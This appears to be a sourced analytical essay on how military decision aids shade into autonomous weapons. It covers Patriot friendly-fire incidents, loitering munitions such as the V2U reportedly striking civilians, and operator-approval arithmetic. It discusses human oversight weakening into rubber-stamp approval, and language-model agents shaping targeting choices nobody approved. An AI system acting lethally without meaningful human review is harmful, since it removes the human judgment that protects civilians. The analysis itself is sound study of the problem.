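# The Boundary Between Military Decision Aids and Autonomous Weapons

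## Decision aids, autonomous weapons and the targeting process

A military decision aid is software that gives people information, predictions or recommendations for a military decision and leaves the decision to them. An example is a program that searches drone footage for tanks and marks them on an officer's map. A decision aid that relies on artificial intelligence is usually called an AI decision-support system. An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention, such as a ship's gun that detects an incoming missile and shoots at it without anyone pressing a button.

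Computerised decision aids and autonomous weapons both have long histories. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), lists weapons with autonomous functions that armed forces have fielded for decades, including the Phalanx gun on warships, the US Navy's Aegis combat system, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system and the Harpy class of loitering munitions, which are one-way attack drones that can wait over an area before they strike. Older decision aids mostly followed rules that programmers wrote by hand, while many newer ones use machine learning, in which software derives rules from example data.

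Interest in decision aids grew after reports that Israel had used them in Gaza, and Russia and Ukraine in their war. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, by Blanchard and Bruun (2025) of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), explains why it matters in practice whether a system is labelled a decision aid or an autonomous weapon. States have debated autonomous weapons in a United Nations expert group since 2016, but as of mid-2025 they had no forum for decision aids. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions also requires states to review the legality of each new weapon, but it is much less clear that they must review advisory software.

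### The targeting cycle

Armed forces organise attacks around a targeting cycle in which they set goals, identify targets, carry out the attack and assess the result. National doctrines divide the work differently, and Blanchard and Bruun condensed several of them into these four phases. Suppose a truck-mounted rocket launcher fires on a town every night and hides by day in an orchard beside a farm.

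In the first phase, before anyone has chosen a particular truck to attack, a senior commander decides what the attacks should achieve. In this example, the commander ranks stopping the rocket fire above other goals, such as cutting the enemy's fuel supply.

In the second phase, intelligence analysts trace the rockets back to the orchard, study drone pictures and intercepted calls, and conclude that a particular truck is the launcher. They propose it as a target. Planners choose a weapon and estimate how many people are likely to be in the farmhouse. An authorized commander then approves the target or removes it from the list.

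The third phase is the attack. The truck may have moved since the analysts last saw it, so the crew has to find it again, confirm that it is the same truck, check whether anyone has wandered into the orchard, and decide whether to fire.

In the fourth phase, analysts examine new pictures to judge whether the launcher was destroyed or only scorched. They report back to the commanders, who order another strike or move on.

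In real operations, the phases overlap and repeat, and a launcher that opens fire without warning may be identified and attacked within minutes. Even when the phases run in order, no single person makes the decision to use force. The crew fires in the third phase, but relies on choices that other people made hours or days earlier. Software that informs those choices can therefore influence an attack without being involved in firing the weapon.

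### What decision aids and autonomous weapons do

A decision aid may describe, predict, recommend, or do all three. It describes when it sorts through information and flags what is relevant, such as rocket tubes on a truck in an orchard. It predicts when it forecasts what will happen, for instance that the truck will leave the orchard after dark. It recommends when it proposes an action, such as putting the truck at the top of tonight's target list or striking it with artillery before sunset.

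How much work a decision aid leaves for its user depends heavily on what it produces. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation and guardian of the laws of war, illustrates the range in its comments on *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, Arthur Holland Michel's 2024 study for the ICRC. At one end, software classifies a vehicle as an armoured fighting vehicle. At the other, it reports 85% confidence that the vehicle is a threatening enemy tank and names long-range artillery as the best response. An officer who receives only the classification still has to work out whose vehicle it is, whether it poses a threat and what to do about it, while one who receives the fuller output can simply agree. The ICRC urges particular caution about tools that predict or recommend.

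An autonomous weapon both selects a target and attacks it. Selecting here means choosing the particular object to hit. A missile that steers itself towards a truck after an operator has locked it on to that truck is not an autonomous weapon, because a person selected the target. US policy classes such a missile as a semi-autonomous weapon.

People still make decisions about the use of an autonomous weapon, but earlier and in more general terms. A commander might send a loitering munition over an orchard district for two hours, set to strike anything that matches the outline of a particular type of launcher. The commander has chosen the type of target, the place and the period, but which truck gets hit, if any, depends on what the sensors detect. An autonomous weapon does not require artificial intelligence, and some definitions include landmines.

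Blanchard and Bruun begin by comparing where the two kinds of system operate in the targeting cycle. Autonomous weapons operate only in the attack phase, while decision aids can operate throughout, although Blanchard and Bruun regard their use for setting overall goals as more an aspiration than a fact. In the second phase, an aid may nominate people as targets because their daily movements resemble those of known suspects. In the third, it may track a target that someone has already chosen. Israel's "Where's Daddy?" system reportedly uses mobile phone locations to alert operators when such a person reaches a given place. In the fourth, an aid may estimate damage.

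An autonomous weapon also causes harm more directly than a decision aid. Suppose the software mistakes a farmer's lorry, loaded with irrigation pipes, for the rocket launcher. An autonomous weapon would hit the lorry unless something prevented the attack. A decision aid would produce a wrong entry on a list, and the farmer would be harmed only if a person believed the entry and acted on it.

The safeguards therefore differ. Designers and commanders can limit an autonomous weapon in advance to certain types of target, an area and a duration, and give an operator some means of stopping the attack. Safeguards for decision aids depend on whether users can challenge, correct or ignore the output.

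Decision aids are not necessarily safer than autonomous weapons. The person between a decision aid's output and a strike protects the farmer only by checking that output, and Blanchard and Bruun warn that speed, combined with automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgment or other evidence), can turn users into passive approvers. A decision aid also influences what its users look at. If it ranks the lorry first out of two hundred vehicles, analysts will spend their time on the lorry and may never reach the real launcher further down the list. For this reason, Blanchard and Bruun consider the effect of decision aids on the human role to be in a sense more complex and wide-ranging than that of autonomous weapons.

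### People in and on the loop

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, an attack proceeds unless a person stops it. In practice, the difference is that if the operator does nothing, perhaps because of distraction or a dead screen, the weapon fires only when the human is on the loop.

A weapon with a human on the loop is still an autonomous weapon, since it needs no further human input to attack. It is usually called an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. Usage varies, and the encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) treats "on the loop" as another name for semi-autonomous. But the entry also contains an example that shows why the ability to intervene does not determine whether a weapon is autonomous. A commander switches on a sentry gun that shoots at anything moving within a certain area. The commander could switch it off again, but the gun still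 selects and attacks targets itself. The entry adds that with fast defensive weapons such as Phalanx, a human's ability to monitor and react is slight compared with the machine's. How useful an off switch is therefore depends on how much time the operator has to use it.

### What the law requires of an attacker

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, places three main duties on anyone who plans or carries out an attack. Distinction requires them to aim only at combatants and military objects, not at civilians or civilian property. Proportionality forbids them to attack if they expect the incidental harm to civilians to be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. The duty of precautions requires them to do everything feasible to avoid or reduce civilian harm.

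These duties fall on people, and the ICRC holds that nobody can pass them to a machine. Commanders may use software to help. The law expects them to assess the information available from all sources, and a good decision aid may help them do that better. But in the ICRC's view, a commander who relies on a single output to decide that an object is a lawful target has probably not done enough. The difficulty is clearest with proportionality. Software might estimate that four people are asleep in the farmhouse, but whether four deaths would be excessive for the sake of one rocket launcher is a value judgment that sensors cannot measure.

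The timing of these judgments also differs. The user of an autonomous weapon has to make them before activating it, and they can become outdated while the weapon is in the air, for example if a family arrives in the orchard in the second hour. The user of a decision aid makes them after seeing its output, so it is unclear how much the output has already determined the user's answer.

### The Patriot's two firing modes

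A single machine, such as the Patriot, can meet the definitions of both a decision aid and an autonomous weapon. The Patriot is the US Army's main air and missile defence system, and 18 countries operate it, according to *Patriot*, a profile by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). A typical battery has a radar, a control station for the crew and several launchers. The radar detects an object, and software classifies it, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile.

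Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who has worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars*. In semi-automatic mode, which Blanchard and Bruun call manual, the system fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts it. Switching from semi-automatic to automatic therefore turns a decision aid wired to a launcher, with a human in the loop, into an autonomous weapon, with a human on the loop, even though the radar and missiles stay the same.

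The Patriot's automatic mode took its logic from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and misidentification is more likely. When the army first fielded it in 1984, official guidance was not to use the automatic mode. That changed with the 1991 Gulf War, when crews faced Iraqi ballistic missiles that left too little time for step-by-step human control. By Hawley's account, the army came out of the war trusting the mode far too much.

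*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that US Patriot units fired on 11 occasions during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They hit ballistic missiles nine times and friendly aircraft twice, killing three aircrew.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot's display showed an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The system sent an electronic query to which a friendly aircraft should reply automatically, and got no answer, probably because the Tornado's equipment had lost power. The crew had about a minute to decide, and launched. Had it waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. (The inquiry also blamed "autonomous"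 operation, but by this it meant that the battery was working without its own communications link to headquarters.)

On this account, the Patriot served as a decision aid, and its advice was wrong. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* likewise describes the crew as acting on its computer's recommendation. Hawley, however, attributes both shoot-downs to the army's reliance on automatic mode, which leaves some doubt about how much the crew's decision contributed.

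The other aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted targets checked again before any shot, so they had units keep the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby. The system could then fire only after someone returned a launcher to ready status. About a week later, a false ballistic missile track appeared on the screen. Patriot radars working close together could produce such "ghost tracks", according to *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents. The officer in charge gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. Because the system was in automatic mode, returning the launchers to ready made it fire, so a person took the last step before launch without deciding to attack anything. The interceptor found no ballistic missile and homed in on the F/A-18.

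One can locate the failure in at least three places: the system's design, its settings and the conduct of its crew. The British inquiry found that the Patriot software's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were far too broad, because they covered types from all over the world and not just those Iraq was thought to have. *Machine Failing* traces the design problem back to development, when the contractor tested whether operators could cope only after it was too late to change the basic design. The F/A-18 case points to settings, since the same order would have launched nothing with the switch in the other position. The British inquiry also noted that the army had trained its crews to engage early and trust the system, which points to conduct. Hawley concludes that an automated system in the hands of a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", whatever its switch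 position.

Whether a system is advisory could depend on its design, its settings or the conduct of its user. Anyone drawing a line between advice and autonomous attack has to know which of these to examine. An inspector can study a design before a weapon enters service, but settings can change in a second in the field, and only someone watching the crew at work can see their conduct.

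## How a decision aid gains independent action step by step

Operators can switch the Patriot from a decision aid to an autonomous weapon because its designers built in both modes. Most systems change more slowly. An armed force might buy software that marks vehicles in drone footage, a year later add a function that ranks them, and then connect the ranking to a munition. Each purchase looks like an improvement to an existing tool, so the force can acquire an autonomous weapon without anyone signing an order for one.

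### The levels of automation

Engineers have a scale for describing such changes. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, set out ten ways in which a computer and a person can share a decision:

1. The computer gives no help, and the person decides and acts.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
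4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and always informs the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and its own program determines whether to inform the person.
10. It decides and acts alone, and ignores the person.

Level 5 corresponds to a human in the loop and level 6 to a human on the loop. From level 7 up, the person finds out about an action after it has happened, if at all.

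Parasuraman and colleagues also divided the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each to a different degree. When a missile steers itself towards a truck that an officer has picked, carrying out the attack is highly automated, but choosing the target is hardly automated. A manufacturer who calls the missile "autonomous" and an official who calls it "human-controlled" may both be right, because they are describing different functions.

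### Six steps in targeting

Applying the scale to the rocket launcher in the orchard gives six steps. The levels in the last column refer only to choosing an action.

| Step | Software | Settings | Human's task | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag an object | Detects a shape and labels it a possible launcher | Output goes to a screen | Work out what the object is and whether it matters | 1 |
| Rank targets | Scores many objects against the commander's priorities | Output goes to a screen | Choose from a list | 2–3 |
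| Recommend a weapon | Matches a target to weapons by range, effect and flight time | Output goes to a screen or a draft order | Accept or reject one plan | 4 |
| Attack on approval | Sends the order to a weapon and guides it | Weapon stays locked until someone approves | Say yes or no | 5 |
| Attack unless vetoed | The same, plus a countdown | Weapon unlocks when the countdown ends | Notice mistakes in time to stop them | 6 |
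| Attack and report | The same, without the countdown | Weapon is free to fire within a set area, period and target type | Set the limits beforehand and read the report | 7 |

Each move up to the fourth step requires new engineering. To rank targets, a program needs the commander's priorities in a form it can use for scoring. To recommend a weapon, it needs current data on which batteries have ammunition and where friendly troops are. To attack on approval, it needs a connection from the screen to the launcher.

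After that, the engineering becomes much easier. Software that can attack on approval can already find a target, propose it and guide a weapon to it. To make it attack unless vetoed, a programmer adds a timer or an operator picks a different option from a menu. The move from the fourth step to the fifth, which creates an autonomous weapon, can therefore be one of the easiest in the sequence. Making the move safely is harder, because the software now has to be right in every case where the person would previously have said no.

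The human's task changes at every step, even when the software barely changes. An officer given a ranked list still compares targets, but one given a single plan only has to judge whether it is good enough. If the system acts unless the officer vetoes the plan, not responding counts as consent, even if the officer was not paying attention.

### Weapons that finish an attack alone

Real weapons do not always go through these steps in order. Some first gained independence at the end of the attack, after a person had chosen the target.

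The Switchblade 600 is an anti-tank loitering munition small enough for soldiers to carry. Its American manufacturer, AeroVironment, announced it in 2020 with a compulsory arming sequence that kept a person in the loop and a "wave-off" feature for cancelling an attack, according to ASDNews' *AeroVironment Introduces Family of Loitering Missile Systems* (2020). A person therefore had to approve an attack and could still veto it afterwards. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* adds that earlier versions carried terminal guidance, onboard software that steers a munition to its target in the last part of its flight. Operators flew the munition most of the way and gave up control only at the final dive, but the guidance could keep pursuing a selected target after the data link failed.

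While the communications link works, an operator who sees a child run out beside the target tank can call off the attack. If the link fails, the operator can no longer intervene, and the munition aborts or continues according to a preset rule. US policy still classes a munition that continues as semi-autonomous, because a person selected the tank.

In October 2025, AeroVironment showed a second version of the Switchblade, Block 2. A company representative said in Overt Defense's *AUSA 2025* (2025) that a better processor allowed automatic target recognition, to reduce the operator's workload, and that a few armed forces already had the weapon. According to the company's description in Warrior Maven's *Tank Destroying Switchblade Drone Now More Lethal Multi Domain*, a human identifies and selects the target, and the optics and control system do the rest. These are the manufacturer's descriptions,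 not test results. If they are accurate, the munition can find a vehicle by itself and can hit one by itself. The operator's selection connects these two abilities, and a software update could in principle replace it.

Russia has put similar terminal guidance into a much cheaper drone, the Molniya, which is made largely of foam and plywood. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, the operator locks on to a target, and if jamming cuts the link, the drone completes the attack without further input. Every mass-produced version has this function, and Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025.

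The Molniya's software follows a moving, high-contrast patch in the camera image and cannot tell a tank from a tractor. The operator's choice of target therefore determines what the Molniya attacks only as long as the software follows the right patch. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes footage from January 2024 in which a more expensive Russian munition, the Lancet-3, locked on to an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.

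### Operation Spiderweb

The same function may have been used in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases on 1 June 2025. Agents of Ukraine's Security Service (SBU) smuggled small drones into Russia and hid them in containers on trucks near the bases. The SBU's head, Vasyl Malyuk, said in Interfax-Ukraine's *SBU chief on 'Operation Spiderweb'* (2025) that the operation involved 117 drones and that each operator had received a specific aircraft to attack and a model of the terrain. People had therefore chosen the targets before the drones took off.

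It is less clear what the drones then did by themselves. The SBU said that some lost their signal and switched to "performing a mission using artificial intelligence along a preplanned route", and that their warheads went off automatically on contact with a designated target. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) quotes this statement and notes that released footage shows the control software of ArduPilot, an autopilot that can fly a drone through stored waypoints. Janes thinks operators probably took manual control near the targets. Chatham House's *Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) describes ArduPilot as an old open-source program popular with hobbyists, and says it kept drones on course when pilots temporarily lost contact. Neither following a stored route nor detonating on impact requires artificial intelligence.

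Just Security makes the stronger claim that the drones could identify and prioritise targets with onboard computer vision. If so, a drone that had lost contact might have picked one bomber from a row of them, which goes well beyond flying a stored route. The footage supports the more modest account that people steered at least some of the drones. The only source for the claim that others finished alone is the SBU, which has an interest in impressing its enemy. Ukraine put the Russian losses at 41 aircraft, but Janes could identify 12 as destroyed, two as damaged and eight as possibly damaged.

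### Approval as a setting

The Altius drones of the American company Anduril can reportedly do more than their operators allow. They work with Lattice, Anduril's software for coordinating groups of drones. Unmanned Systems Technology's *Anduril Demonstrates Lattice for Mission Autonomy at US Army EDGE23 Exercise* (2023) describes an exercise in which one drone searched a wide area for air-defence radars. When it picked up signals, Lattice sent a pair of Altius drones, one with sensors and one with a warhead, to locate the source. A soldier then designated the site as hostile and authorised the strike.

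The software had found the object and assigned a weapon to it before the soldier acted. Just Security reports that Anduril has marketed the Altius as having an operator "on the loop". But in a 2023 interview, Anduril's chief executive said an operator must make the final decision to attack or abort. Just Security concludes that the Altius could operate as an autonomous weapon but reportedly operates as a semi-autonomous one.

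A Lattice demonstration in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sneak Peek* includes such a restriction. A mission planner uses the software to draw a boundary for drones to patrol and to require them to request permission before engaging. During the simulated flight, the software requests authorisation and an engineer gives it by voice. Planners can presumably also leave this requirement off, although a simulation does not establish what a version in military service permits. The evidence about the Altius, on both its restraint and its capability, also comes mostly from Anduril.

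### Weapons that may choose their own targets

Russia's V2U, a loitering munition, may have reached the end of the sequence. Ukraine's military intelligence directorate, the HUR, published its findings on captured V2Us in June 2025. According to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025), the drone has a camera, stored images for navigating without satellite signals, and an Nvidia AI computing module. The HUR says the V2U can search for and select targets autonomously. The examined drones also had a mobile-network connection that let a person fly them.

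In May 2025, Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian expert who inspects captured drones, reported that seven V2Us had formed a circle over the village of Velykyi Burluk and then dived at vehicles by a parcel depot and people at a market. Long War Journal writes that if the targets were civilian and the drones chose them, the software may be bad at telling civilian from military targets, or its programmers may have set it to treat civilian vehicles as valid targets because soldiers on both sides use them. CSIS describes the attack with fewer caveats, as a case of autonomous target selection. But CSIS also reports that V2Us recovered in June and July still contained modems, so an operator could have been directing the attack in May.

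V2Us recovered in October and November 2025 provided stronger evidence, because they had no modem or other means of outside communication. CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system. Without a modem, nobody could approve or stop an attack after launch, but that alone doesn't show that the drone chose its target, because a crew can load the coordinates of a building or a bridge before take-off. The drone's recognition software makes target selection plausible, but Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* notes that how well the software works depends on how well its developers trained it.

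A drone without a link cannot report back either. If these V2Us do select targets, their engineers have taken them past the attack-and-report level to somewhere near level 10, partly by removing a component.

Weapons that choose their own targets are much older than the V2U. The Israeli Harpy, from around 1990, did everything in the sequence without a person. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a SIPRI study by Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017), explains that in this family of weapons, a crew programs an area and launches the munition. When it arrives, it switches on a seeker that detects radar signals, and it attacks a radar it finds. The newer Harpy NG can follow stored rules that rank radars by priority, and if it cannot find the highest-priority radar, it moves on to the next.

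The Harpy could do this with the computers of its day because air-defence radars have to transmit to work and can be identified by their signals. A truck in an orchard emits no such signal, so software has to recognise it by its appearance. That kind of software has existed since the 1970s, but Boulanin and Verbruggen found in 2017 that its performance dropped quickly in cluttered surroundings and bad weather. Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, interviewed in Al-Monitor's *'A moral red line'?* (2026), considers AI-enhanced drones new because they can adapt to their surroundings and attack targets that nobody determined beforehand. Improvements in recognition have therefore mainly widened the range of things a weapon can attack alone.

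### Maven and the software route

Software can move through the same steps without being part of a particular weapon. The best-known example is Maven, which the US Department of Defense started in 2017. It first labeled objects in drone video, because analysts could not watch all the footage.

By early 2024, Maven had helped to narrow down targets for American air strikes in the Middle East, according to a Bloomberg interview with Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command. Central Command had also tried software that proposed weapons and an order of attack, but Moore said its proposals were frequently worse than human planners' own.

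The software has since been connected to weapons. Palantir, the American data company behind the current version, told Janes (2026) in May that parts of the process can run automatically, so that once an operator approves a target, the system completes the link from the sensor to the weapon. In trials, a soldier in the field approved targeting information and passed it on by phone or tablet. This is the fourth step in the sequence, attack on approval. Polly Scully, who leads Palantir's British defence business, said that a human remains in the loop and called the system "adaptable to the requirement of the military", meaning that the customer has some say over how it works. Palantir's account describes what the product can do but does not establish how much of this any armed force has authorised in combat.

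*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes how this kind of software first combines raw intelligence from many sources into a picture of the situation, and then generates, evaluates and ranks possible responses. The paper also describes another Palantir product, MetaConstellation, which the company says can automatically notify users when conditions they have defined are met. A user might write a rule such as "if a rocket launcher appears within range of our artillery, alert the duty officer". If the system were connected to the guns, someone could change the end of that rule to send an order to fire, without giving the system any new ability to find launchers.

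Language models may move decision aids further toward independent action. A language model is software trained on large amounts of text that can answer questions and write instructions. An agent is a language model that can also use other programs to pursue a goal over several steps. The American company Scale AI uses the term "agentic warfare" for systems that, in words quoted by Just Security, "plan, test, and execute, multi-step actions". The company presents them as teammates that offer commanders possible courses of action.

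Suppose a commander tells an agent to find a way to stop the rocket fire on the town. The agent might search old imagery, redirect a drone to the orchard, discard four of five suspected hiding places, compare artillery with an air strike, and draft an order for the commander to approve. The commander is in the loop for the attack, but nobody approved the agent's earlier choices that shaped the order, such as which hiding places to discard. A scale based only on the final decision would rate the agent at level 5, the same as a simple program that asks permission to fire at a single marked truck.

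Just Security finds it unclear how the Pentagon's definitions, which concern weapons, apply to agentic systems. It also suggests that independence may in future lie more in the network connecting many weapons than in any single weapon. In its view, the war in Iran already shows AI advising on or automating tasks before and after a weapon is fired. This is evidence of growing use of decision aids in 2026, but not that agents are running attacks from beginning to end.

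### Four pressures towards independence

Armed forces rarely set out to remove people from decisions for its own sake. Four practical pressures push them in that direction.

In Ukraine, jamming is the most visible reason for giving drones more independence. A drone that depends on an operator's signal is useless when the enemy jams that signal, so designers have to decide what it does next. It can fly home, circle until contact returns, continue to a target that someone has already chosen, or look for a target itself. The Molniya continues to its chosen target, and the later V2U may search for its own. Removing the modem also leaves the enemy with no control signal to jam. Wood and colleagues call the more limited use of AI to finish an attack after a lost connection "last mile targeting".

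Short reaction times matter most in defence. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that most weapons able to select and attack targets alone are defensive, work under human supervision, and are supposed to fire by themselves only when a person could not respond in time. Patriot crews faced this time pressure from Iraqi missiles in 1991. Decision aids can create the same pressure in offensive operations, because when identification takes seconds, a two-minute approval becomes the slowest step. Robin Geiss, director of the UN's disarmament research institute, said in Global Issues' *AI on track to ‘crowd out’ human decision-making in warfare* (2026) that AI is shortening the time between finding and striking a target and letting forces attack unprecedented numbers of targets a day.

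The third pressure comes from giving each operator more machines. Defense One's *Lattice for Mission Autonomy* (2023) reports that large military drones still need people to fly them, control their cameras and study their pictures. Lattice aims to put a team of machines under one person, which only works if each machine needs little of that person's attention.

Habitual approval is slower and harder to see. An operator who has approved two hundred correct recommendations in a row has little reason to examine the next one as closely as the first. The approval step remains, but it contributes less and less, and it can become a formality that may start to look like a waste of time. A 99% approval rate does not by itself show that the software is reliable enough to act unless someone objects, because the rate would be the same if operators had stopped checking. A commander could still draw that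 conclusion and use it to argue for abolishing the approval step.

### When approval has to become a veto

The more machines an operator supervises, the less time the operator has to consider each request to attack. If one operator supervises *N* drones, and each sends *r* requests a minute for permission to attack, the operator receives *N* × *r* requests a minute and has 60/(*N* × *r*) seconds for each.

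Now suppose that a proper check takes *c* seconds. In that time, the operator looks at the picture, compares the location with the known positions of friendly troops, and searches for civilians nearby. Approval can keep up only if

*c* ≤ 60/(*N* × *r*), or equivalently *N* ≤ 60/(*r* × *c*).

If each drone sends a request every two minutes (*r* = 0.5) and a check takes 20 seconds, one operator can handle at most six drones. The figures are invented, but any request rate and checking time would limit how many drones one operator can handle.

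| Drones | Seconds per request | Share of requests the operator can check properly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | All |
| 6 | 20 | All, without a break |
| 12 | 10 | Half |
| 40 | 3 | 15% |

With twelve drones, six requests arrive every minute and the operator can check three, so the queue grows by three a minute while the targets move away. The force can add a second operator, fly fewer drones or accept that many targets will escape. It can have the software filter out weaker requests, which gives the software more influence over what gets attacked. It can let the operator spend only ten seconds on each request, half the time a check takes. Or it can switch to a veto, so that an attack goes ahead unless the operator stops it.

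A force has to replace approval with a veto only if it insists on more than 60/(*r* × *c*) drones, refuses to add people, and wants every request acted on promptly. A force can keep the approval button if it accepts that its operators will press it without checking each request properly.

Replacing approval with a veto does not give the operator any more time. With twelve drones, the operator can still examine only three of the six attacks proposed each minute. The other three, which would have waited for approval, now go ahead unchecked, including any proposed by mistake.

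The average also understates the operator's workload at busy times. Drones that reach an enemy column together will send their requests together. If twelve requests arrive at once and each takes 20 seconds to review, the last one waits 220 seconds before the operator looks at it. A system that copes when requests are few may therefore need more staff, or a veto in place of prior approval, during the few minutes when it matters most. Better recognition software could reduce the number of requests by discarding false alarms, or increase it by finding targets that older software missed.

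Ukraine avoided the problem in Operation Spiderweb by assigning each operator a target aircraft in advance. Operators flew one drone at a time, so nobody had to work through a queue. This approach requires many skilled operators, and Malyuk says he gathered the best from the SBU's special operations unit.

### Whether the movement is inevitable

Geiss has warned that AI is "on track to crowding out human decision-making" in military affairs, but this is not inevitable. Several armed forces that could build or use autonomous weapons have not done so.

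Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States all started to develop loitering munitions that could find and attack targets on their own, but cancelled them before they entered service. One American programme, LOCAAS, ran from 1990 to 2007. Boulanin and Verbruggen name controversy over autonomous targeting as a key reason for the cancellations, along with technical problems and cost. The US Air Force was reportedly reluctant to own a weapon that it could not control at all times. Because technical problems and cost also contributed, the cancellations do not show that such reluctance alone would have ended the programmes.

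The Harpy's history is better evidence, because that autonomous weapon already existed and worked. Its Israeli successors, the Harop and the Harpy NG, kept the fully autonomous mode but added one in which an operator supervises the weapon and can abort the attack until a few seconds before impact. The autonomous mode appears to be only for attacks on air defences. When Azerbaijan used the Harop in Nagorno-Karabakh in April 2016, against targets that included artillery and a bus carrying volunteers, it reportedly used the mode with a human in the loop. The human operator made the weapon more useful against targets that do not emit radio signals.

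Jamming also has other remedies. The Institute for the Study of War found that both Russia and Ukraine ran into difficulties with machine-learning drones in 2024 and early 2025 and turned to drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. These drones get their instructions through the cable, so radio jamming does not affect them and the operator keeps control to the end. But the cable adds weight and reduces range and payload, so CSIS sees an advantage in the Molniya's onboard guidance. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that AI was improving particular functions of Ukrainian systems, such as recognising targets and navigating the last stretch, without making whole systems autonomous.

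These cases show that a system need not reach the end of the sequence. They are compatible with the claim that armed forces tend to move systems along it when links fail or time runs short and the alternatives are expensive. The V2U lost its modem within months of its first reported use in combat.

How long a force can hold back probably depends on how it does so. The countries that cancelled their munitions would have needed years to revive them, but the US Army only had to stop advising its Patriot crews against using the automatic mode.

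## The case for giving these systems more independence

People who favour giving weapons and targeting software more independence think that withholding it also leads to the deaths of soldiers and perhaps civilians. They make four main arguments: one person could direct many machines, machines could take over the most dangerous tasks, machines might spare more civilians than soldiers do because they don't feel fear or fatigue, and an army that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't.

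### One person for many machines

The manpower argument starts from the fact that Britain has too few soldiers to match Russia person for person. The head of the British Army wants a single brigade of a few thousand soldiers to be able to defeat a far larger Russian combined arms army. Tollast, Sylvia and Savill (2026), in *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, work out what that brigade would face. The combined arms army's headquarters alone would present at least 40 to 45 targets, and one such army recently had 170 drone crews.

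The argument has three premises: machines are easier to obtain than trained people, operators' attention limits how many machines a force can use at once, and software can take over flying, searching and aiming without making each machine much less useful. If all three hold, a force can achieve more with the same number of people by handing these tasks to software. Armed forces call this force multiplication.

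Suppose a force has 100 drones, each with its own operator. If software lets one operator run ten drones, the force needs only 10 operators, or could fly 1,000 drones with the 100 it has. But this calculation leaves out the people who launch, repair and rearm the drones and the analysts who study the footage. Staffing per drone would fall tenfold only if the force also needed a tenth as many of these people for each drone.

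If an operator supervises ten drones instead of one, and each drone also needs *s* support staff, then each drone requires 0.1 + *s* people instead of 1 + *s*. The same number of people can therefore field (1 + *s*)/(0.1 + *s*) times as many drones.

| Support staff per drone | People for 100 drones, one operator each | People for 100 drones, one operator per ten | Drones from the same number of people |
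|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 10 times as many |
| 0.5 | 150 | 60 | 2.5 times |
| 1 | 200 | 110 | 1.8 times |
| 2 | 300 | 210 | 1.4 times |
| 4 | 500 | 410 | 1.2 times |

The staffing figures are invented, but the pattern holds for any other figures. If each drone needs two support staff, even software that needed no operators would give the force only 1.5 times as many drones.

Supporters can reply that software reduces support staff too. One-way drones never come back for repair, and Tollast and colleagues expect shared targeting platforms to need fewer staff because many tasks become automatic or redundant. If support fell from two people per drone to one for every two drones, and operators from one per drone to one for every ten, the force could field five times as many drones with the same number of people. The manpower argument therefore depends on automating analysis as much as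 flight, because ten drones produce ten times the footage of one and people must watch whatever software can't analyze.

### Taking soldiers out of danger

Soldiers sometimes have to enter a building that may hold a gunman, or drive ammunition along a road under shellfire. If a machine can do the job as well, sending a soldier risks a life unnecessarily. Federico Borsari, an analyst writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, says one general purpose of autonomy is to reduce the risk to personnel. Borsari expects the largest shift in tasks such as reconnaissance, resupply and acting as decoys, and a more limited one in attacking targets.

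Keeping people out of danger is a strong argument for using machines, but a remote-controlled truck already protects its driver. Independence adds protection when the operator would otherwise have to stay near the front to keep in contact with the machine. Transmitting can also give away the operator's position. Tollast and colleagues consider it critical for British forces to identify signals from Russian drone crews' ground stations, and Russia has the same reason to look for British ones. A drone that needs no signal after launch lets its crew switch off the transmitter and leave.

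### Arkin's argument about civilians

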